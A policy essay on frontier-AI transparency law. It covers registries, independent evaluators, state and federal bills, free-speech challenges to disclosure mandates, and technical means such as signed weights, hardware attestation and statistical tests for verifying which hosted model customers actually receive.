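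The main reason to leave companies this freedom is that the science of testing AI is young and, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, lacks rigour. A company that can replace a poor test as soon as a better one appears may learn more than a company that has to keep running the official test. However, their historical examples do not all favour flexibility. California's building code sets the maximum height of a stair at 7.5 inches, and this has not stopped builders from putting up houses. Regulators also re-evaluate pesticides that are already on the market. But the building code took a great deal of trial and error to reach its present form, and AI testing has had only a few years of it.

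### A registry with set fields and dates

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, would give companies less choice over what they report. They propose that each national government keep a database of frontier models and that developers enter a model before they deploy it. The entry would include:

- the model's size, general design and open-source status
- the computing power used in training, retraining and post-training
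- the amount, type and provenance of the training data
- the method and results of any evaluations the developer ran
- the security measures that protect the model, and how the developer monitors it after release

Twice a year, the developer would have to either confirm that each entry was still accurate or update it. To limit the work, a developer could group related models into families and maintain entries only for the most capable ones.

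The idea comes from industries where registration is routine. The US Food and Drug Administration records the model and version of each medical device in a database so that officials can trace the device throughout its life. The EU requires companies to register, and submit safety data for, any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Without a similar requirement for AI, officials depend on what developers volunteer. McKernon and colleagues argue that governments need the same basic information about AI before they can enforce a rule or write a better one.

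The proposal would impose strict paperwork requirements but few others. It would not require licences or set a safety standard that models must meet. The government would run the registry itself, with little outsourcing, and could keep parts of it confidential. Developers that failed to register would face fines set as a share of annual turnover. Companies that use frontier models would also have to check that those models were registered, which would give developers a commercial reason to comply.

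A publisher could complete a twice-yearly review without running any new tests. In September, M's publisher could truthfully confirm that M-1 solved 40% of the hacking tasks in March, without testing M-2. The entry records evaluations "conducted by the developer", so a developer that never tested for hacking would have nothing to report under that heading. An official could at least see that gap and ask about it. But if the publisher waited for the scheduled review, the fine-tuning in May would not appear in the registry until about two months after the company had released the weights publicly.

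### Outside verifiers and the power to stop a model

In June 2026, a year after Anthropic's disclosure proposal, Amodei wrote that the risks had become clear and that it was time to "go beyond transparency". He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical inspection, and said that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fall short. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out the details and states that transparency alone is not sufficient and that "self-assessment is not enough".

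Under the framework, a large developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. In a published review, the evaluator would then say whether the reasoning was sound, whether the redactions were justified and whether it agreed with the developer about the level of risk. The developer generally could not control what the evaluator wrote, except to protect confidential information.

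Developers would have to publish a new system card when a model is materially more capable than earlier ones, or when they deploy it with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. The second condition would probably cover the July release of M-2's weights, which SB 53 may not cover.

Anthropic was less definite about the power to stop a model. It listed possible remedies, from fines to limits on models already in use, and possible restraints on the agency applying them. One option would let the agency act only through a court. Another would let it act only on specific grounds, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own view of the risk.

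One argument for outside review is that even a long report can leave things out. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's concession in September that Anthropic's own documents run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". By November he was asking for evaluators to work inside the companies with employee-like access, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such an evaluator could ask why the report left out a test that a regulator with only the report may not know about.

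### Where the supporters disagree

Supporters of a fixed format argue that comparison is impossible when publishers choose how to report their results. Suppose a rival of M's publisher reports that its model solves 55% of the same hacking tasks, but with internet access and five attempts at each. Both companies have disclosed their results truthfully, but a reader still can't tell which model is better at hacking. A registry that listed both results in the same field, along with the methods, would show that the test conditions differed. To make the results comparable, the law would have to prescribe the test as well as the reporting format.

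Supporters of discretion reply that a prescribed test would soon be out of date, and the registry proposal shows how quickly this can happen. Its summary lists the model's size and the computing power used in training as information to report, which were sensible measures in September 2024. It omits the computing power that a model may use on each answer, which has since become a major source of new ability. To add it, a government would have to notice the omission and change the rule. Bommasani and colleagues also argue from the history of the internet that early choices can last much longer than anyone intended.

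Many supporters of outside verification share this dislike of fixed rules. In *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, argues that lawmakers cannot write perfect, permanent rules and that competing verifiers can adapt faster. But if verifiers each choose their own methods, the comparison problem could return, with evaluators rather than publishers having the discretion.

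Critics of both kinds of disclosure law object that the publisher is still the only source of the information. A well-designed form can be complete and up to date but still wrong. Even an accurate report of serious danger changes nothing if no official has the power to act on it.

The weak point of outside verification is that few people can yet do it. Anthropic concedes in its framework that a mature group of independent evaluators does not exist. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law calls for severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that these requirements depend on methods that nobody has developed yet, so the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as a list of duties. These gaps are a good reason to phase the duties in but a weaker reason to wait, because evaluators may not invest in better methods until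 a law creates demand for them.

How to pay evaluators is a harder problem. Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that a common fund could pay them. The registry would avoid this problem because officials would run it, but they would mostly keep records. Judging whether a model is safe would take far more expertise, which Anthropic hopes a government agency will eventually have.

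### Who backs each approach, and what they stand to gain

Disclosure rules that leave developers discretion have had the most success in the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, with laws or bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Anthropic stood to gain from this approach in 2025. It already published a safety policy and system cards, so its proposal would have required little change from it while making less open rivals catch up. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, since one reason for having a law is to lock in existing good practice.

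Parts of the registry idea have been taken up more widely than the registry itself. The EU code includes a standard form and six-monthly updates. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act would create a public federal registry of large developers, but not of their models.

The FRONTIER Act is also the main bill proposing licensed outside verification. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) announced in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while noting some flaws. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised its use of verifiers in place of static rules. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supports it but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Encode,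 an advocacy group, called it much better than the June draft but said important issues remained. A sponsor of the bill collected these comments, so they show the breadth of support but not the extent of opposition. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft, later came to support the bill too, according to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases.

OpenAI partly joined them on 15 September 2026, when Lehane told lawmakers that the company supported the bill's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as support for only parts of the bill and as OpenAI's first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment. A week earlier, the company had endorsed SB 813, a California bill on designating independent assessors. Lehane wrote that recent jumps in capability had led the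 company to support some bills it had previously declined to endorse.

OpenAI has commercial reasons for its position. It and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and a settled national law would give investors some certainty. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that OpenAI is asking for measures that rich laboratories already take and that a smaller firm would need a new department to manage. This objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act's verifier duty, which applies only to the bill's top tier of developers. Lehane also wants start-ups exempted. OpenAI probably has more to gain from replacing many state laws with one federal standard than from burdening smaller firms.

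A disclosure duty can also benefit the companies it binds. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Under such a law, publishing a report would protect the company as well as inform the public. Anthropic, by contrast, says in its June framework that compliance should not confer immunity. But it would have companies tell the government and one another about attempts to copy their models through distillation, which would improve security and also help Anthropic protect its product from cheaper imitators.

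Anthropic's commitment to outside verification came into question in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and the department would have to persuade a federal court to let it block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak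 AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, concluded that the company's business interests had won.

The June framework had listed the court requirement as an option, so the requirement was not a reversal. The treatment of evaluators is harder to reconcile with the framework, which had warned about the behaviour Bullock predicted. The framework had also recommended that Congress override state laws only if the federal regime matched or exceeded its strongest proposals. Anthropic has since told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company will rewrite it.

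Some of the experts behind these proposals now have commercial ties too. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, collaborated on the registry proposal and helped write the Carnegie study, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie study, now works at OpenAI. Both did this work before they moved, so their new jobs are not evidence that the companies shaped it. But Singer was a lead writer of both the California report and the Carnegie study, so the Carnegie study is partly a defence of its writers' own idea, not an independent endorsement.

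## The case against putting these duties into law

Opponents generally accept that publishers know more about their models than anyone else, but they doubt that a statute can make publishers disclose the useful part of that knowledge without too great a burden. Some also doubt that the US Constitution allows it. Their objections vary in strength across the three duties. Most are serious for a duty to run a prescribed test every six months but fairly weak against a duty to say which snapshot a publisher tested.

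### Immature testing methods

To require a specific test by law, legislators need to know which tests matter, and even supporters of regulation such as Bommasani and colleagues concede that the science of testing lacks rigour. If Congress had written the tests of a few years ago into law, companies would still have to run them, and their testers would have less time for better ones. A good score on an outdated test could also reassure officials who don't know that it is outdated.

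Official forms also tend to grow. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010 draft, published 2011) that lawmakers answer each new problem by adding another item. Their example is food labels, which started simple and have since gained allergy warnings, countries of origin and more detailed lists of nutrients.

The best reply is that a law can specify what a publisher must record while letting it decide how to test. For each test, the law could require a record of the model snapshot, tools, number of attempts and safeguards used. Those details stay useful when the tests change, because they help readers decide how far to trust an old score.

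Provenance duties depend even less on the science of testing, and they could improve it. AI researchers told a US appeals court in July that undisclosed training data can conceal benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination means that test questions were among the training examples, so a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

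This reply works less well for scheduled retesting. If the law prescribes no test, a publisher could meet its deadline without running one, as it could under the registry proposal. If the law does prescribe one, the publisher may spend money on a test that nobody trusts. As a compromise, the law could set the date and the question, such as whether the product could now give serious help to a hacker, and require the publisher to defend its choice of method. The EU code does roughly this, but the results are hard to compare.

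### Small firms and open publication

Much of the cost of disclosure is fixed. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that collecting data, drafting forms and training staff cost about the same in a large firm as in a small one, so the small firm pays more per sale. In some American states, vocational schools must report on as many as twenty topics, which is much harder for a school with a few dozen students than for a large one.

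Legislators usually answer the objection that such duties would burden small companies by setting a size threshold. New York City's calorie-labelling law applied only to chains of 15 or more restaurants, and California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act likewise place most of their duties on large developers. The FRONTIER Act would cover some companies with modest revenue, but only those that had spent heavily on AI, and a yearly audit is unlikely to ruin such a company. The objection is stronger in Europe, where the stricter duties depend on computing power and have no revenue threshold, so a public research institute that trained a large enough model would have to meet them.

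Thresholds do little to help publishers of open-weight models, whose main difficulty is that they don't control the copies. If they had to retest a model whenever it gained a powerful new tool, they would be responsible for tools that strangers build without telling them. Their safest course would be to stop releasing weights, and outside researchers would lose the models they can study most freely.

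A sensible law would therefore limit each duty to what the publisher controls. It could require thorough testing before the publisher releases the weights, including an attempt to remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, and further reports only when the publisher issues a new version or learns of a serious problem. Open release also makes some duties easier to meet, since anyone can hash the file or repeat the tests. But such a law wouldn't require anyone with the money to test to report on the copy of M-2 that a stranger modified in August. Opponents are right that a law can't easily close that gap without discouraging open release.

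### Attackers and rivals

A precise report can help people misuse a model. M's publisher says its filter blocks 98% of requests for help with biological weapons, and describing the 2% it misses would show people how to get past it.

Rivals are the bigger concern in xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, California's training-data law. Elon Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) summarizes its claim that the law violates the Fifth Amendment, which protects private property, by forcing it to disclose trade secrets. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI obtained the material from other people. That is only a partial answer, because a selection of data can be valuable even when every item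 came from someone else.

The better answer to the trade-secret objection is that AB 2013 requires very little disclosure. A developer must describe its general sources, give approximate sizes in ranges, and say whether the data include copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok trained on her drawings may find the name of a dataset and the period of collection, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. A rival would not learn much from these disclosures either. The EU also requires a public data summary, so California's law may put few additional secrets at risk.

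xAI complains as well that AB 2013 doesn't say how much detail it requires, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it fits badly with the complaint about secrets, since a vague law leaves a company room to write in general terms. Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply, according to CAIDP.

The usual way to handle dangerous details is to give officials a full report and the public a redacted one. Someone independent then has to check the redactions, or the publisher can hide embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones. The agency that receives the full reports also has to protect them, because unredacted safety reports from every leading company, held in one place, would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

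### Reports that nobody uses

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main objection, which is much broader, is that mandated disclosure regularly fails. They reached this conclusion after finding several hundred disclosure requirements in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and reviewing studies of how well such requirements work for loans, medical consent, contracts and other subjects. Disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, firms assemble and present it honestly, and readers find, understand and use it. Readers seldom do, because someone choosing a mortgage or an operation faces an unfamiliar decision, has little wish to study it, and receives far more disclosures from other firms than anyone could read.

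Ben-Shahar (2014) argues in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." *Defending Disclosure*, a review in The Regulatory Review of the book of that name, replies that he and his coauthor Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Their own draft is more moderate, accepting that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it and that very simple information can help. For example, Los Angeles County makes restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, which seems to have influenced diners and led restaurants to improve.

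The argument applies well to ordinary users of AI, few of whom will read a 300-page system card. It applies much less to the officials who receive safety reports under the EU code, because they read them as part of their job and can question the publisher and order it to act. It also applies less to companies that build products on AI models, because they choose between models repeatedly and often employ people who can interpret a test score.

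Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that expert readers need a mandate, because consumer watchdogs can get information without one and often test products themselves. That is less true of a hosted AI model. An outside tester can measure what the model does with its filter on, but can't find out what the weights could do without the filter or what went into the training data. A mandate would give experts that information.

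Other parts of the critique still apply when the readers are experts. The publisher writes the report, probably with lawyers who worry about how a frank sentence would look in a lawsuit. Officials have limited time too, and would soon start skimming if every publisher sent a full report on every snapshot. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write that drug warnings already contain so much that they numb the people they are meant to protect. For AI, this favours a few reports with well-chosen triggers over frequent ones.

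Disclosure can also weaken other protections. American judges can strike out an oppressive contract term that the seller hid, but they are less likely to do so if the seller disclosed it on the proper form. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, could have a similar effect, because publishing safety reports would help protect a developer from liability. Lawmakers may also feel that a disclosure law is enough, though that has not happened with frontier AI so far. Within a year of California's disclosure law, members of Congress had proposed outside verifiers and Anthropic had called for them too.

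### Compelled speech

In the United States, a company can argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. When a state orders a company to publish information about its product, it regulates what the company says. The company's chances depend heavily on which of three tests the judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain them:

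- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
- Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case, applies to commercial speech such as advertising. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
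- *Zauderer* review, from another case, is the most lenient. It applies to compulsory commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most laws that get this test survive.

Judges used to apply the lenient test to most factual disclosures by businesses. That became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court held that abortion was too controversial a subject for the test to cover notices that California required from pregnancy centres. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has also used strict scrutiny to block two of the state's reporting laws. One required social media companies to report on how they handled hate speech, misinformation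 and other topics chosen by the state. The other required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and what they were doing about those risks.

The children's law is an awkward precedent for SB 53, which also requires companies to describe the risks of their products and how they try to reduce them. Experts disagree about catastrophic risk from AI at least as much as they do about glyphosate.

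xAI's case over AB 2013 is an early test of how judges will treat AI disclosures. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case continues. He found that the data summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he still chose the intermediate test, because the Supreme Court has used the lenient one only for misleading advertising. He thought it too early to decide whether the law demands more than it needs to, and warned that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". On 18 November the company asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

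The company wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling in its favour could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. However, two of AB 2013's defenders told the publication they expected California to win. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but judges there might find it persuasive.

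A decision on climate disclosures gives a better idea of where the Ninth Circuit may draw the line. On 9 November, in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, a divided panel allowed California to make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges treated those reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about the company that matter to investors. The panel found that a requirement to report emissions from suppliers and other third parties was probably unconstitutional, as was a separate law on climate-risk reports. That law would have made companies give predictions and value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions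 Disclosures in Place* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court could still change it.

If the reasoning stands, most provenance duties look fairly safe, because the snapshot tested, the computing power used and the sources of training data are all facts about the publisher's own work. A duty to report how strangers modify downloaded weights would be harder to defend, because it concerns other people's conduct. A duty to publish a judgement on whether catastrophic risk is low would be hardest of all to defend. California could reply that SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, and the judges in the social media case suggested that a state may require companies to publish their existing policies. But SB 53 also requires large developers to have a framework, so the comparison is imperfect. The First Amendment is probably less of an obstacle to a duty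 to retest than to a duty to publish the results, because retesting is an action rather than speech.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. Legislators should also make sure that each part of a law can stand if a court strikes down another. In the climate case, a trial judge must now decide whether the valid emissions rules can stand without the provision on third parties. If they can't, the whole law could fall.

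The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, gives the broader reply in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, which describes its brief in support of California. The institute argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

However, a law carefully drafted to require only legally safe facts would leave out the publisher's reasons for thinking its model is safe, which are the main point of the EU's safety report. The judges in the climate case also noted that California could regulate emissions directly instead. For AI, direct regulation would mean safety standards or bans, which most publishers would probably like less than writing a report.

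### Differing state rules

A publisher that sells across the United States has to follow each state's law. New York and California already set different deadlines for reporting a safety incident, and they could interpret "substantially modified" differently. If more states passed such laws, lawyers would spend more time on variations of the same report, and the public would learn little more. OpenAI's Chris Lehane is among those who want a single national standard. The business groups in the climate case also claimed that California was unduly burdening interstate commerce, and AI companies could make the same argument. November's ruling dealt only with speech, not with the commerce claim.

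So far the differences are manageable, because the two laws are otherwise similar and a company can meet both incident deadlines by keeping to the shorter one. The objection is also a better argument for a federal law than for having no duties. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, publishers would have no national rule to follow. Lawsuits can also create a patchwork. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups defending AB 2013, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably".

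### The alternatives

Of the alternatives to a legal duty, voluntary standards are the easiest to change when testing methods improve, and they raise no problem of compelled speech. The judges in the climate reporting case named voluntary reporting as a less restrictive option than a mandate. But a company can decline to join, as Meta did with the EU code, or leave when its commitments become burdensome.

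Buyers can write their own rules into contracts. A hospital could insist on a specific snapshot of a model, advance notice of any change and time to retest. A contract can be much more specific than a statute, and a large customer has the leverage to enforce it. But small customers usually have to accept the publisher's terms, and even the hospital's contract would not protect people outside it whom the model might harm.

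An insurer could read disclosures with the expertise that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's ordinary consumer lacks. It could demand test results before setting a price and new ones after a major update, using whatever method worked best at the time. But catastrophes are rare, so insurers have few past claims to work from, and the damage could exceed any policy. A publisher also has little reason to buy cover unless it expects to be liable.

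Liability for harm gives the publisher a reason to test without prescribing the method. It deters less when the potential damage exceeds the company's assets. It also requires the victim to show which model caused the harm. Someone injured with the help of August's modified copy of M-2 would have to trace its lineage and then find the stranger who uploaded it. Courts would need good provenance records, but a publisher that expects to be sued has little reason to keep them voluntarily.

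Governments can also test models by agreement with the publisher. This gives officials experience, keeps dangerous details private, and avoids compelling the publisher to speak. But the publisher can refuse, or hand over a different snapshot from the one it sells. The climate judges suggested that a state could produce its own estimates of third-party emissions instead of demanding them from companies. That is reasonable for emissions, which officials can estimate roughly from industry averages. But officials can't estimate M-2's hacking ability from the average model, or even from M-1's score, so they would still need the publisher to give them M-2.

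## Can outsiders tell which model they are being served?

Outsiders usually cannot tell which hosted model they are being served. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compare them with a published hash, but a customer of a hosted model receives only answers and a name the publisher supplies. The model served under that name could be the snapshot the publisher tested, a later one or a compressed copy, and the answers would often look much the same.

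A compulsory report, or a fresh test every six months, is worth much less if outsiders can't tell whether it covers the model customers are being served. An opponent of legal duties could fairly object that they would produce paperwork about an unidentified product, and a supporter could answer that the law should therefore start by requiring publishers to identify the model they serve.

Publishers might deliberately deceive users about which model they are serving, but sometimes they don't know themselves. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's servers that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompts of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X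 on three occasions.

### What publishers disclose

The best evidence on current practice is the Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026. It scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, safety tests and support for outside monitoring. It also scored seven hosting companies, such as Together AI and Amazon's Bedrock, on four separate questions.

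One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies. When all nine companies got zero on a question, the two of them searched for counterexamples.

The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. All nine companies use version identifiers, and seven publish quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it tested, and it does so only partially, because some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. No company gives outsiders a way to match an answer from its API to the evaluation of the model that produced it. An API may return a precise snapshot name with every answer, but customers cannot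 independently verify that the name is right. Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

OpenAI documented the GPT-5 release well, but its forty-page system card does not connect the safety scores to the model names developers use. The card gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers request snapshots by names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". One extra line matching the two sets of names would have let an auditor with access to the dated snapshot tell whether the published scores apply to it.

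DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" each time it replaced the underlying model so that customers' software would keep working, and it disclosed the replacements in its release notes. But a safety score labelled only "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of ten releases.

Hosting companies make it even harder to tell which model is being served. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can behave differently on the two services. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

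The Scorecard measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A zero doesn't show that a company swapped models or kept poor internal records. Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list during the study, and a second rater might have judged some borderline cases differently. The central finding is still fairly robust, because a single company with a working link between answers and evaluations would have refuted it, and the study found none.

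### Contracts that restrict outside testing

Outsiders could test the models themselves, but Abraham and Bucknall found that only three of the nine companies' terms of service clearly leave them free to do so. Cohere prohibits use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products that they could plausibly apply to benchmarking.

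Counting all six as restrictive is probably a little too strict for the last five, since a university or a regulator isn't building a competing product. A commercial testing firm with AI companies among its clients has more reason to worry. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a set of triggers for retesting. They also propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Without some such protection, publishers would still have a say under a disclosure law over who may check their reports.

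### Hashes and signatures

For downloadable weights, the technical problem is largely solved. Weights are numbers, so nobody can spot tampering by reading them, and Google (2025) recommends cryptographic signing for that reason. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format for it. The publisher hashes every file in a release, including the weights and settings files, and signs a single list of the hashes with a secret key. A user hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list and checks that the signature belongs to the publisher. The check fails if anyone has altered a file.

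Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes free software that signs a model with one command and verifies it with another. IBM has started to sign models in its open-weight Granite family.

A valid signature shows who released the files and that they haven't changed since, but not that the publisher tested them. In the invented example of Model M, a signed copy of M-2 would still have come with a report on M-1. A law could close that gap by requiring the report to include the hash of the tested weights.

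The same rule could cover hosted models, because a hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. It would prevent a publisher from later changing its account of what it had tested, which would help a regulator who inspected the servers but not a customer, who has no file to hash. Replicate, a hosting company that labels each deployment with a hash, has the strongest link that Abraham and Bucknall found, but its customers still have to trust that it runs the files it names. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif observes that existing signatures protect stored files and that no production system signs each answer to tie it to a model version.

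### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation is meant to let customers verify remotely what software a provider is running. Some chips can run software in an enclave, an encrypted area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. A customer can check the signature against the chip maker's records before trusting the service.

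Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to design a complete chain from a safety test to a customer's answer:

1. The chip starts an enclave and signs a measurement of its software, so that the publisher and the auditor can both check what they are dealing with.
2. The publisher sends in its weights and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted. Neither can see the other's material.
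3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score. The statement goes into a public log.
4. The publisher later loads the model into an enclave that serves customers. The software there hashes the weights and stops if they don't match the log. Every answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model, the prompt and the test score.

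This would provide nearly everything the Scorecard found missing, without requiring the publisher to reveal its weights. But the prototype was far too slow for commercial use. It ran a small, compressed Llama model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with $0.12 for an uncompressed copy on a graphics chip without an enclave.

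Newer hardware has removed most of that penalty. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the protection slowed a small model's output by less than 3% on one NVIDIA H100 chip under heavy use. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a much larger model (229 billion parameters) on newer chips. The protection reduced output by about 1.5% on four chips and about 3% on eight, although standard software not tuned for the purpose could lose 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they used a sound method, comparing the same machine with the protection on and off. They did not measure the overhead of attestation itself or of spreading one model over several machines, which the largest frontier models may require.

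Their study also assumed that the enclave was secure. Cai and colleagues point out that attestation moves the customer's trust from the publisher to the chip maker. Researchers have found several attacks on enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from different makers so that no single chip has to be secure, but a flaw in any of them could then leak the weights.

How much attestation proves depends on what the publisher puts inside the enclave. In the *Attestable Audits* design, the customer's prompt goes straight into the enclave and the signed statement includes it, so nobody can add instructions on the way. A commercial chatbot's system prompt, router, filters and tools are often on other servers. If the publisher attested only the weights, it could rewrite the system prompt or weaken a filter without invalidating any certificate. Moving those parts into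 the enclave would solve this, but each urgent fix to a filter would then need a new certificate, and someone would have to judge whether the change mattered.

Some important tests are run on a different model from the one on sale, such as Anthropic's biological tests on a variant of Mythos 5 without refusal training. Perfect attestation would show that the weights differed, but the publisher would still have to argue that the two models were similar enough for the results to apply to the one on sale.

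A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof could show that a given model produced an answer, and no one would have to trust the chip. The technique is very far from practical for language models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with seven billion parameters.

### Tests that use only the answers

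If a publisher won't cooperate, outsiders have to work from its model's answers. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because Cai and colleagues could usually change the reply with one line in the system prompt. Testers also can't rely on getting identical answers from the same model. Karvonen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to one input over 1,000 runs, even though it was set to always pick the most likely token. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware caused the variation.

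Researchers therefore compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. Their test compares the differences between the two sets with the differences within each set, and flags the service if the sets differ by more than chance would explain. With false alarms held to 5%, it detected compressed, watermarked and similarly altered models a median of 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024 they tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and 11 didn't match the weights Meta had released.

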